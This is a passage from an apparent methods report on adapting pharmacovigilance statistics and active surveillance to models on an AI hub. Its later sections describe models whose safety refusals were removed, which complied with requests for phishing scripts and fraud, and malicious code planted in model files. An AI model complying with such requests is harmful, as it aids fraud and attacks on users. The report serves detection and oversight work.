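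The choice of event term can hide a signal even when every report is coded correctly. Fusaroli and colleagues found only three reports of "respiratory tract infection" with tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukemia, when two were expected. When they included related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109 reports when 83 were expected, a clear excess. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, a broad group of nerve disorders showed no clear excess (23 reports, 16 expected), but two specific disorders within it did (10 reports, 2 expected; and 3 reports, 0.1 expected).

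Trying several levels of the dictionary helps, but each attempt is another opportunity for a chance finding. Sometimes the dictionary has no suitable term. MedDRA has no preferred term for avascular necrosis, so reports of bone death in the hip are coded under the same general term as many reports of bone death in the jaw. Qi and colleagues removed 9,804 of 33,964 reports because other details suggested the jaw. A hub's dictionary would be new, so it would probably have more such gaps at first.

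### Confounding, and corrections that backfire

Confounding occurs when a third factor makes both the use of a product and the harm, or reports of the harm, more likely. Fusaroli and colleagues give four examples in which a narrower comparison changes the result.

| Drug and harm | Whole database: reports (expected) | Narrower comparison: reports (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine and slow growth | 36 (11) | Children aged 28 days to 2 years: 34 (31) |
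| Insulin and stroke | 167 (114) | People taking a drug for diabetes: 81 (166) |
| Hydrochlorothiazide and cough | 512 (455) | Without ACE inhibitors, which cause cough: 322 (331) |
| Finasteride and breast cancer | 59 (47) | Men: 47 (1) |

In the first three cases, the apparent excess disappears. Babies receive the polio vaccine, and slow growth is a childhood problem. Diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often prescribe the blood pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide with ACE inhibitors. Finasteride shows the opposite error. Most people who take it are men, who rarely get breast cancer, so comparing them with everyone hides a large excess among men. That excess may have a cause other than the drug, since patient registry studies disagree about finasteride.

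Each of these has a plausible counterpart on a hub. If distressed people are more likely to use companion chatbots, those models will have more reports of self-harm whether or not they contribute to it. A harmless model that people often run with a badly designed search tool could be blamed for the tool's results. A model used mainly by children could have a serious problem that does not show up in a comparison with all users. Confounding would probably be about as strong as for drugs but harder to correct, because drug reports often include age, sex and the reason for treatment, while hub users may not want to give such details.

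Missing details limit the correction even for drugs. Among reports that did not mention diabetes, strokes were still reported with insulin somewhat more often than expected, though the excess was not clear. Nearly all of the patients taking insulin must have had diabetes, since insulin has no other common use. So an analyst can trust a recorded reason for use more than the absence of one.

Restricting an analysis to serious reports seems sensible but can also create a new bias, which statisticians call collider bias. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug, is a known cause of heart damage, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it, against 152 expected. Among serious reports only, there are 261 against 291 expected, and the signal disappears. Cancer patients are frail, so even their minor reactions are often reported as serious and stay in the analysis. Most minor reports about other drugs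 drop out. Because heart failure is nearly always serious, it then makes up a larger share of the remaining reports for those drugs, which raises the expected count for pembrolizumab.

A hub could bias its comparison of models by analysing only the reports that its staff had marked as urgent. If staff marked every report about models that don't refuse requests, but only the worst reports about other models, the models that don't refuse could appear to have an ordinary share of severe harms.

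Outside events can also affect a signal differently depending on whether the comparator is restricted or the whole database. Bai (2025), in *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System*, studied a well-known muscle-damaging interaction between an HIV medicine and a cholesterol drug. During the pandemic, when doctors used a related antiviral for COVID-19, the signal weakened when compared with the whole database but strengthened when compared with similar cholesterol drugs. An analyst who saw only one of these results could misjudge whether the problem was growing.

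### Masking

One product's many reports of a harm can hide another product's signal. In the invented database of 20,000 reports, 800 are of harm E. Suppose model H has 100 reports, six of them of E. Its PRR is

(6 / 100) / (794 / 19,900) = 1.5

with a 95% interval of 0.7 to 3.3, so nobody would investigate it. But suppose one notorious family has 1,000 reports, of which 600 are of E. Without that family, H's PRR is

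(6 / 100) / (194 / 18,900) = 5.8

with an interval of 2.7 to 12.9. H's own reports have not changed. The notorious family had raised E's share of the other reports from 1% to 4%, which made H's 6% look almost ordinary. Shrinkage does not solve this problem. The lower limit of H's IC is −0.9 with the family in the database and 0.7 without it.

Masking of this kind delayed a real signal by about seven years. The antidepressant venlafaxine has many more reports of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) than expected, but the excess became visible in VigiBase only in 2010. Statins, which are cholesterol drugs, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and still account for 43% of all reports of it. Fusaroli and colleagues found that without the statin reports, the venlafaxine signal would have appeared in 2003.

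Researchers disagree somewhat about how often masking matters. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) examined nearly 50,000 pairs of drugs and harms. In EudraVigilance, some masking affected about 60% of pairs, but important masking affected only 0.003%, which would be one or two pairs. Yet removing the product responsible for the most masking revealed 974 additional statistical signals, some of them true, so evidently even masking that isn't classed as "important" can keep a pair below the signal threshold.

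COVID-19 vaccines provided a more recent test by bringing a huge number of reports into EudraVigilance. *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting* (Micallef, Dogné and colleagues, 2023) recalculated 52 signals without the vaccine reports. Five signals that those reports had masked rose above the threshold. For heavy menstrual bleeding with caplacizumab, a treatment for a rare clotting disorder, the lower limit of the ROR rose from 0.98 to 3.47. One signal fell below the threshold, so the vaccine reports had probably created it. Overall, the vaccine reports had strengthened 35 of the 52 signals and weakened only 15. A large number of reports about other harms makes the harm under study look rarer in the comparator, which inflates the ratio.

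Masking would probably be stronger on a hub, at least at first. Maignen and colleagues found that it mainly affects harms with few reports, and in a new database most harms would have few. A few well-known model families could also dominate any narrow comparator. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, methylphenidate made up 51.3% of the reports used to compare drugs for the same condition, and using it as the sole comparator produced 4.8 times as many signals for the other drugs. The Qwen or DeepSeek models could easily make up a similar share of the reports about coding.

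The correction is to repeat the calculation for each harm without the product that has the most reports of it. This raises every other model's PRR for that harm. In the invented database, the share of a model's reports that must be of E for its PRR to exceed 1 would fall from just over 4% to just over 1%, and Family F's PRR would rise from 5.1 to 20. The hub should therefore show both results and use the second mainly to find models that the first missed.

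### Unknown models and famous ones

Victims often can't identify the model used to harm them, so a famous one may get the blame. Suppose 100 people find fake sexual pictures of themselves, all made with the same model variant. If 80 can't name a model, 15 guess the same famous model and five identify the variant correctly, the famous model will have three times as many reports as the variant actually used. This problem is milder in drug reporting because most patients have the packet, which names the drug.

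A hub could accept a report's identification of the model only if evidence supports it, such as settings saved in the picture file. But the confirmed cases would come mostly from pictures that people passed on directly, with the settings intact, and the models behind them may not be typical. Analysts should also count the cases where the model is unidentified. These cases can't contribute to any model's ratio, but they would show whether the harm was becoming more common.

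Incident databases that rely on news probably overrepresent famous products even more, since journalists rarely write about obscure variants. No published study appears to measure this bias.

Adding these archives to a hub's own reports would give well-known model families many more reports of newsworthy harms, which could mask the same harms in other families. Analysing the two sources separately would be better.

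### Organized and false reports

Lawsuits can generate many reports of a drug harm. VigiBase has 886 reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95% of them listed the same seven problems, including hair loss, pain and emotional distress. That combination occurred only six other times in the database, so most of the reports probably came from a single lawsuit. Without them, 67 reports remained, against 97 expected.

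In the FDA's data, lawyers submitted 84.5% of the reports of bone death with the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, which was the subject of mass litigation in the United States. Qi and colleagues calculated a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 157.9 from all reports but only 6.3 from those by health professionals. The ROR was 6.2 in Canada's database and 10.5 in Japan's, both of which contain fewer reports prompted by lawyers. The litigation therefore exaggerated the signal about 25-fold but did not create it. Deleting every report from a lawyer would not have fully removed this bias, because reports that law firms prompt can also arrive from patients or manufacturers with the reporter's occupation left blank.

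These reports may well come from people with real injuries, but a hub would also have to deal with rivals or campaigners who invent them. Accounts are free, and software can already create uploads on the hub, so it could presumably write plausible reports too. Three false reports of E would be enough to flag a variant that had 20 reports, none of them of E, because they would raise its PRR to 3.3, with a lower limit of 1.1. Under the IC, it would take five.

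An uploader could also use false reports to hide a real problem. Family F has 12 reports of E out of 60. If its owner added 120 invented complaints about slow answers, F's PRR would fall from 5.1 to 1.7 and its lower limit to just below 1. Reviewers could easily overlook this because few people expect developers to file false complaints about their own models.

Some of the corrections used for drug reports would help. Analysts could search for unusual combinations of details, as with docetaxel, and recalculate the ratio using only reports from people they have reason to trust. Qi and colleagues kept a signal only if it still met all their criteria in reports from health professionals and retained at least half its original strength. A hub can't rely on reporters' profession, but it could give more weight to established accounts, to reports that include automatic records from the program that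 ran the model, and to outputs that staff have reproduced.

Verification would exclude many victims, who may have no account and no access to the model, and would favor technically skilled users. A well-organized attacker could still pass it by preparing accounts months in advance, or by running the model and reporting real but trivial outputs. The hub should keep unverified reports and read the serious ones, but not restrict a model because of them alone. If a ratio is high only among unverified reports, that is a reason to check where those reports came from before examining the model.

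### Mass-produced studies and the READUS-PV guideline

Public access to reports creates another problem because anybody can calculate thousands of ratios and publish the striking ones. According to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), researchers published about 100 studies in 2021 that searched the FDA's database for signals, and 600 in 2024. The journal Expert Opinion on Drug Safety published 174 of them in 2024, nearly 60% of its papers that year, even though it was rejecting more than 80% of the ones it received. In July 2025 it stopped considering uninvited submissions of this kind.

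Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist at Grenoble Alpes University Hospital, told Retraction Watch that many of these papers have no research question. One presented pulmonary hypertension as a possible side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. He also called it redundant to use several disproportionality measures at once, which fits Candore and colleagues' finding that the choice of measure makes little difference. He worries that such papers will lead patients to stop taking useful drugs. *The Rising Misuse of Pharmacovigilance Reporting Systems* (2025), a preprint by Khouri and other specialists, adds that many of the papers are hard to tell apart from the output of paper mills, businesses that produce research papers for sale.

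Banning the papers would also block useful ones. Khouri points out that a disproportionality analysis suggested a link between the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer that later studies supported. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast *How to perform better disproportionality analyses*, Michele Fusaroli argues that rejected papers will appear in other journals. He would prefer journals to require authors to read the individual reports and check their findings against other evidence. Frontiers, another publisher, now requires independent validation. Between July 2024 and September 2025, its pharmacology journal rejected 739 papers that used the FDA's database.

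Reading the reports can also reveal harms that the ratios miss. VigiBase has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight in patients taking the asthma drug montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected. The Uppsala center nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports in eight countries. In four cases the reaction went away after the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient resumed it.

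Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection*, introduced a guideline called READUS-PV because published studies were often poorly reported. They cite earlier surveys in which more than 75% of published analyses left out details needed to understand or reproduce them, and more than two-thirds overstated or misinterpreted their results. A panel of 34 experts agreed on 32 recommendations for a paper's main text and 12 for its abstract. Under the guideline, authors should state why they did the analysis, which database and comparator they used, how they prepared the data, what threshold they chose and how many reports they excluded at each stage. They should also give a confidence interval for every result and make clear that the analysis alone cannot prove cause or measure how often a harm occurs.

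The guideline covers how to describe a study, so a badly designed analysis can still follow it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* objects that no one has yet shown that the guideline reduces false positives. Some studies also don't follow it. *Pemphigoid associated with quinolone antibiotics*, a commentary on a study of the FDA's data, criticizes that study for giving incomplete information about duplicates, the comparator and the number of tests.

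A hub that published its reports should expect the same flood of papers, some of them written by employees of competing developers. It could attach a short version of READUS-PV to the data and ask authors for a few details that drug researchers don't need, including whether they counted variants or families, which file versions they included, and whether anyone reran the model to check the reports. It could require these details for access to the full reports, but it would have little control over how people used the public ones.

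## Rare harms, missing usage figures and false alarms

Even without these biases, a database would have three problems that people lump together as "the base-rate problem". A base rate is how common something is in a population. Without knowing how often people use a model, an analyst can't turn a count of reports into a rate of harm. A harm may also be so rare that a model with few users never gets a report of it. And if few models are hazardous, most of the models that a test flags will be harmless. Better usage figures would help analysts calculate rates but wouldn't reduce false alarms, so a hub needs to treat these problems separately.

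### From reports to rates

Calculating a rate of harm requires knowing exposure, meaning how much people use the product. Reporting ratios do not include exposure. Suppose the earlier database of 20,000 reports, 800 of which describe harm E, includes these three models.

| | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 60 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Reports of E | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| PRR for E | 5.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
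| Uses | 120,000 | 12 million | 120,000 |
| Reports of E per million uses | 100 | 1 | 400 |
| Frequency of E, if people report 5% of cases | 1 in 500 uses | 1 in 50,000 uses | 1 in 125 uses |

Models X and Y have the same ratio for harm E, but E is 100 times as frequent with X. Model Z is the worst of the three, yet its ratio is ordinary because it often causes every other harm too. Disproportionality analysis would flag X and Y but miss Z, so a hub should also compare models by total reports per use, even if its usage figures are rough.

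The last row of the table comes from

frequency of harm = reports / (uses × share of cases reported)

and on a real hub both numbers in the denominator would be guesses. If X had somewhere between 100,000 and 10 million uses, and people reported between 1% and 10% of cases, its 12 reports would fit any frequency from 1 in 83 to 1 in 83,000.

Reports also can't show how severe a product's harms usually are. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* compares four databases and warns that the share of deaths among reports greatly overstates how often reactions are fatal, since people are much less likely to report mild ones. Missing outcomes distort the figures further. Deaths make up 22.4% of the reports with a recorded outcome in VAERS, the US vaccine database, and 11.7% in the FDA's drug database. But only 8.0% of VAERS reports record an outcome, compared with 60.7% of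 the drug reports. The ranking reverses when recorded deaths are measured as a share of all reports, at about 2% for vaccines and 7% for drugs.

### Downloads and hosted-service logs

Longpre and colleagues call downloads, the obvious substitute for usage figures on a hub, "at best proxies for real usage". This is partly because of how they are counted. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, even a request for only a file's details counts, so a program can add a download without downloading anything. Every GGUF file counts separately, so someone who copies a folder with ten compressed versions of a model adds ten downloads. Real downloads can also count as zero if the folder lacks a file that the counter recognizes, according to an answer on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*.

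The rule for datasets is stricter. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*, everything that one internet address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download. Applying this rule to models would remove some repeat downloads, but not those from a program that fetches the same model every hour. AI World notes that some people download a model repeatedly to make it look popular, and the rule would do little about that either.

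Hugging Face can identify some automated traffic because requests that coding agents make through its software library carry the agent's name. It has logged tens of millions of these requests. Simply subtracting them would be a mistake, though, because an agent that downloads a model may then use it heavily.

For safety purposes, undercounting is probably the more serious error. Someone who downloads a companion chatbot to a laptop and talks to it every day for a year adds one download, and a company that downloads a model once and offers it to a million customers may also add only one. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of developers, LM Studio's community account had the largest share of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, at 16.4%. LM Studio is a program for running models on personal computers, and AI World points out that its users need to download a model only once.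 The account's download count is therefore an especially poor measure of continued use.

Likes, which users give a model by clicking a button, are no better as a substitute for usage figures. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.36 between models' ranks by monthly downloads and by likes. The AI Wire reports that only one model is in the top 25 on both measures. The small text-search model with 1.55 billion downloads had 5,156 likes, or about one for every 300,000 downloads.

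Companies that run hub models on their own servers have much better figures because they can log how many requests each version answers. Suppose a service has 40 reports of E in 8 million requests for one variant and 30 reports in 600,000 requests for another. The rates are 5 and 50 reports per million requests. The share of cases that people report is still unknown, but it is probably similar for two variants with the same report button and the same kind of customers, so the comparison is reasonably fair. With users' consent, the service could also check a random sample of conversations without relying on reports. If 4 of 10,000 conversations contained the harm, its estimated frequency would be about 1 in 2,500, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,000.

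Harm per task or per conversation would be a better measure than harm per request. A coding agent can send thousands of requests to finish one task, while a person asking for medical advice may send three, so harm per request would make the coding model look very safe.

Hosted logs cover only part of the use of a hub's models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, supplements download counts with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models. Longpre and colleagues considered the same data but chose not to rely on them, because OpenRouter has a limited range of models and users and its figures favor models unavailable through other services. Most variants on the hub will not appear in any such log. People who want a model without refusals may also prefer to run it on their own computers, where nobody records what they ask. A hub could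 use hosted logs to calculate rates for popular models, but it should not assume that other models have the same number of uses per download.

### How many uses it takes to get a report

Suppose a harm occurs once in 10,000 uses and people report 5% of cases, the low end of the estimate for drugs. The hub can then expect one report per 200,000 uses. Because of chance, 200,000 uses are not enough to be confident of getting one. The chance of at least one report is

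1 − e^(−uses × frequency × share reported)

which is only 63% after 200,000 uses and reaches 95% after about 600,000. For a 95% chance of three reports, the usual minimum for a signal, the model needs about 1.26 million uses.

| Frequency of harm | Share reported | Uses for one report | Uses for three | Uses for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 60,000 | 126,000 | 183,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 600,000 | 1.26 million | 1.83 million |
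| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3.0 million | 6.3 million | 9.2 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 6.0 million | 12.6 million | 18.3 million |

Most variants will never come close to these figures. About 86% of models on the hub have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If a variant had 200 downloads and each led to 100 uses (a guess), it would have 20,000 uses. The chance of at least one report of the 1-in-10,000 harm would be 10%, and of at least three, about 1 in 6,500. For a 95% chance of at least three reports, the variant would need 6,300 uses per download.

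Better-known models are also unlikely to draw three reports. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models after removing repeats, an average of about 2,600 each, though a few heavily downloaded models raise that average. At 100 uses per download, a model with 2,600 downloads would have a 14% chance of three reports.

Even this may be optimistic, given how few models receive likes. Of 967,002 models that were at least 300 MiB in size and six months old, Wu and colleagues found that only 66,909, or 7%, had two or more likes. Filling in a report form takes more effort than clicking a like button, so few of the other 93% are likely to receive reports from three people.

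Reports about a small variant can reveal only common faults, which a tester could find by running the model a few hundred times. If a variant has 20,000 uses and 5% of harms are reported, a harm has to occur about once in 160 uses to have a 95% chance of producing three reports. If the variant has no reports, the hub can rule out only harms that occur more often than about once in 330 uses.

### What pooling a family gains and hides

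Pooling variants quickly increases the number of uses. If 63 variants with 20,000 uses each had inherited the same 1-in-10,000 fault, they would together reach the 1.26 million uses needed for three reports. Large families have far more members. Qwen's base models together gain roughly 180 to 210 new variants a day, according to Hugging Face figures quoted by Constellation Research. A single base model with 500 variants of this size would have 10 million uses and about 50 expected reports of the fault.

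These numbers apply only to faults that the whole family shares. Suppose all 500 variants cause a harm once in 10,000 uses, except for one whose maker accidentally made the harm ten times as frequent. That variant would add 0.9 reports to the family's expected total of 50. Nobody would notice the increase in the family's total, which can easily vary by 14 in either direction by chance, or in the variant's own record, which would have one expected report and only an 8% chance of at least three.

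If the variant caused the harm once in 100 uses, its expected number of reports would be ten instead of 0.1. The family's total of about 60 would still be unremarkable, but a check of the variant alone would flag it immediately. But both checks will miss moderately rare faults in small variants.

Counting reports by type of modification could catch some of these harms. If 100 small variants from different families had undergone the same faulty compression, and it made a harm occur once in 1,000 uses instead of once in 10,000, the group would have about 100 reports instead of ten. This works only if somebody records the compression method. If only one small variant has the fault, the hub can't realistically expect enough reports and would have to test the model.

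### When most flags are false

Testing every model brings a different difficulty. Suppose 0.3% of the hub's 2.96 million models are hazardous, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of hazardous models) and a specificity of 99% (it clears 99% of harmless ones). These figures are assumptions, and nobody knows the true share of hazardous models. The test would flag 7,992 of the 8,880 hazardous models. It would also flag 1% of the 2.95 million harmless ones, or 29,511. Its positive predictive value would be

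7,992 / (7,992 + 29,511) = 21%

so about four in five flags would be false, even though the test is right about 99% of the time. If a reviewer spent an hour on each flag, the whole set would take one person about 20 years.

The positive predictive value depends heavily on how common hazardous models are and on the test's specificity. In this table, sensitivity is 90% throughout.

| Share of models that are hazardous | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
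|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 0.3% | 5% | 21% | 73% |
| 3% | 36% | 74% | 97% |

In the original example, raising the sensitivity to 100% would increase the positive predictive value only from 21% to 23%. A developer trying to reduce false alarms should instead work on the harmless models that the test wrongly flags. Before choosing a test, the hub should also estimate how common hazardous models are. If the true share was 0.3%, careful checks of 3,000 randomly chosen models would find about nine hazardous ones, giving an interval from about 0.14% to 0.57%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to tell which row of the table the hub is closest to.

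A hub can reduce false alarms by retesting flagged models or by limiting the test to families where hazards are more common. If one group of families contains 5% of all models but half of the hazardous ones, hazardous models are ten times as common in that group as in the hub overall.

| Approach | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value | Hazardous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
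| One test of every model | 7,992 | 29,511 | 21% | 888 |
| Second test of flagged models, with independent errors | 7,193 | 295 | 96% | 1,687 |
| Second test of flagged models, with shared errors | 7,193 | 8,853 | 45% | 1,687 |
| One test of the high-risk families only | 3,996 | 1,436 | 74% | 4,884 |

The second row is too optimistic because it assumes that the two tests wrongly flag harmless models independently of each other. A harmless model trained to teach computer security might fail both, because it discusses malicious software in detail. The third row assumes that the second test wrongly flags 30% of the harmless models that reach it. To avoid shared errors, the second test should work differently from the first, for example by running the code a model writes instead of looking for suspicious words in it.

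Screening by family saves the most work but misses more than half of the hazardous models. It would also tend to reinforce the hub's original choice of families, because the hub would find hazards only in the families it searched. Testing a small random sample of models from the other families would reduce this risk.

A hub should also expect a larger share of false alarms as it removes hazardous models. If it removed all 7,992 hazardous models that the first test found, only 0.03% of the remaining models would be hazardous. Fewer than 3% of the models flagged by another equally accurate test would then be hazardous. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* found that the share of correct drug safety signals also falls over a product's lifetime, whichever method analysts use.

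### Searching thousands of pairs at once

False alarms also multiply when a program calculates ratios for every model and every harm. *Identifying signals of potentially harmful medications in pregnancy* (Cavadino, Prieto-Merino and Morris, 2018) tested 28,396 combinations of a medicine and a birth defect, using European records of 15,058 fetuses with birth defects whose mothers had taken medicines in early pregnancy. At the usual 5% level, 670 combinations were significant. If no medicine had any effect, up to 1,420 could have been significant by chance, so the 670 were weak evidence of harm.

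The strictest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. That is too strict for a first screen, because it discards many real problems to avoid a few unnecessary checks. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are due to chance, suits screening better. The program calculates a p-value for each pair, meaning the chance of a count at least that high if the model and the harm were unrelated, and sorts the pairs from lowest to highest. It then finds the longest list whose last p-value is no higher than

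chosen rate × position in the list / number of tests

With 10,000 tests and a chosen rate of 10%, the hub could accept a list of 40 pairs if the 40th had a p-value of 0.0004 or less. It should expect about four of the 40 to be chance findings.

Cavadino and colleagues chose a rate of 50%, which reduced the 670 combinations to ten, involving eight medicines. They also tried a "double" version that groups related medicines. It corrects the p-values within each group, keeps the groups whose best result is still strong after a correction across groups, and then corrects again among the medicines in those groups. This gave 25 combinations involving 16 medicines. Six of the 16 medicines were among the 44 that Australian authorities class as high-risk in pregnancy, compared with three of the eight from the single version. *The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, a later account of the network, recommends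 the double version as simple to apply.

Families of models could take the place of groups of medicines, so that a clear signal for one variant would make it easier for others in its family to reach the threshold. Group size matters, since both broader and narrower groups of medicines generally identified fewer high-risk medicines. The 50% rate also seems more acceptable on a hub than in medicine, because checking a false flag may only require running a model, whereas publishing a false flag about a medicine could frighten pregnant women.

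The number of tests on a hub depends on which model-harm pairs are included. With 2.96 million models and 200 event terms, there would be 592 million possible pairs, nearly all with no reports. In *Evaluating risk detection methods to uncover ontogenic-mediated adverse drug effect mechanisms*, 339,741 FDA reports about children contained 519,555 different drug-harm pairs, or about 1.5 per report. The invented hub database has 20,000 reports, each with one model and one harm, so it could contain at most 20,000 different pairs. It makes sense to test only pairs that appear in reports, but the p-values then need adjusting.

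For example, if a million pairs each have 0.01 expected reports and no real problems, about 9,950 of them will have at least one report by chance, each with a p-value of 1% or less. If the program counts only those 9,950 tests, it will accept all of them at a false discovery rate of 1%, although every one is false. To correct this distortion, the program can calculate the chance of the observed count *given that there is at least one report*. One report then has a p-value of 100%, two have about 0.5%, and three have about 0.0017%. Cavadino and colleagues instead kept pairs with fewer than three cases in the calculation but never flagged them.

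Drug researchers disagree on whether to correct for multiple comparisons. *The real-world safety evaluation of the selective NaV1.8 inhibitor suzetrigine* controls the false discovery rate and reports Bonferroni results as a check. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* applies neither, on the grounds that such studies only generate hypotheses and that it required four measures (ROR, PRR, IC and EBGM) to agree. Requiring agreement is weak protection against false alarms, because all four measures use the same reports and usually rise together.

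Some evidence suggests that correcting for false alarms misses few of the signals experts would investigate. *Early Detection of Pharmacovigilance Signals with Automated Methods* (Ahmed, Thiessard and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed the French database month by month and compared the results with 243 investigations that experts had opened. At a false discovery rate of 5%, the paper's preferred method detected 87% of the cases with more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the experts opened an investigation. Opening an investigation doesn't mean that the drug was at fault, so this measures agreement with experts more than accuracy. Requiring more than three reports would also exclude most variants on a hub.

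A false discovery rate of 5% accounts only for chance, so fewer than 95% of the flagged models may be hazardous. Four of the 16 medicines that the double method flagged were types of insulin, and Cavadino and colleagues think the mother's diabetes probably causes the heart defects linked to insulin. Correcting for chance would not remove that association, because it is real.

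## Testing uploaded models directly

A hub can test an uploaded model by running it. Because the hub knows which file it tested and how many answers it collected, it can calculate how often that file produces harmful output in the test. Active surveillance means looking for harm in this way, or by analysing usage data, instead of waiting for reports. If tests are cheap and accurate enough, a hub might hardly need reports or the statistics based on them.

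### The FDA's Sentinel system

Drug regulators practice active surveillance mainly by studying health records. A 2007 law required the FDA to set up a system for this, and it launched Sentinel in 2016 after a long pilot. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025), insurers convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The center sends every insurer the same program, which they run, returning only summary results. In April 2024, the records covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding data. Analysts can see how many people took a drug and how many later became ill, so they can calculate rates of illness, which they can't do from spontaneous reports.

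The FDA mostly uses Sentinel to check suspicions that began elsewhere. For example, its staff read a published case of a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker. They then used Sentinel to find out how often doctors gave beta-blockers to children and how often low blood sugar followed. After combining the results with spontaneous reports and poison center data, the FDA approved a new warning for the whole class.

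The FDA can also use Sentinel to look for harms that nobody suspects. A program called TreeScan searches a hierarchy of diagnoses for any that are unusually common after people start taking a drug. By December 2025 the agency had run such searches on eight products, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with drug companies. Most of the alerts matched known side effects or conditions that the patients already had, such as nausea and obesity for semaglutide. The FDA opened signals for two alerts and closed both at an early stage.

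Health records often lack the details needed to answer a safety question. A Sentinel System (2024) presentation cites a review of 330 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021. The FDA had judged Sentinel's main system insufficient for 197 of them (60%), often because insurance claims contain too little clinical information. The 784 Sentinel analyses completed since 2016 have contributed to 12 labeling changes and one withdrawal. Sentinel results from 2022 to 2024 also helped the FDA conclude in 17 studies that it didn't need to act.

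A hub could copy this arrangement for models that companies run on their own servers. It would send each company a program that counts harmful conversations for each variant, and the company would return only the totals. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can centrally monitor models that people have downloaded. The hub would therefore have to produce its own evidence for most variants.

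### Searching names, descriptions and family links

The easiest method is to read what uploaders write about their models. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched names, tags and model cards on Hugging Face for terms such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered". The search found 8,608 uploads of text-generating models from 1,303 accounts, with 43.1 million recorded downloads by September 2025. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of those downloads, so a hub could cover most downloads of these models by examining only those five accounts.

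This search misses anyone who leaves out the usual words. It also picks up harmless models, because the search terms included "roleplay".

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used links between models and the models and datasets they came from to find models whose uploaders don't mention missing safeguards. One model card, for example, contained nothing about safeguards but named a training dataset known to contain harmful text. The team's program started with 1,218 models and 171 datasets that already had labels and spread those labels along these links through a network of 17,104 models. It classed 11,598 models as uncensored. The team checked a random 84 of these and confirmed that all were uncensored.

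All 84 flags checked were correct, so the true share of correct flags is probably at least 96%. But checking flagged models doesn't measure how many others the program missed. The definition also includes models that never had such safeguards, like Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with over 19 million downloads, so a flag doesn't mean that somebody removed them. Lin, Li and colleagues note that Hugging Face acts on uncensored models only when users report them. People who use these models have little reason to report them, so searching metadata would be an easy improvement.

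### Scanning files for malicious code

A model file can also harm the computer that loads it. Some file formats can contain instructions that run during loading, and some models need extra code that the uploader supplies. Like the contamination of heparin, malicious code in an upload is a fault in one batch.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories containing custom code across five hubs. They used three programs that look for insecure code without running it and a fourth that looks for known malicious patterns. They consider manual review impractical at this scale and automated scanning insufficient.

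Hugging Face already scans uploads, but its labels can be misleading. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that scanners marked harmless models as unsafe because they contained a feature that attackers can also use. It also reports that Hugging Face labeled some malicious test files "Safe" because no scanner supported their format. Labeling such files "not checked" would be more accurate.

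Running a model in a monitored environment can reveal attacks that reading the file does not. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found malicious files this way that the hub's scanner hadn't flagged. Several had no downloads and had names suggesting they were uploaded to demonstrate a weakness in the scanner. These files are better evidence of what an attacker could do than of what users have encountered so far.

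A clean scan also does not show what the model will write. A file with no malicious code can still contain a model that produces ransomware on request.

### Automated safety tests

A program tests a text model's behavior by giving it a fixed set of requests and recording the answers. A second language model, called the judge, decides whether each answer complied. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the 8,608 uploads this way, along with five unmodified models, using 50 requests about subjects such as fraud and election disinformation. The requests were new because people who modify models may have trained them on published test sets.

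The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for the unmodified ones. For harmful instructions, such as to write a phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Larger models were not consistently more or less compliant than smaller ones.

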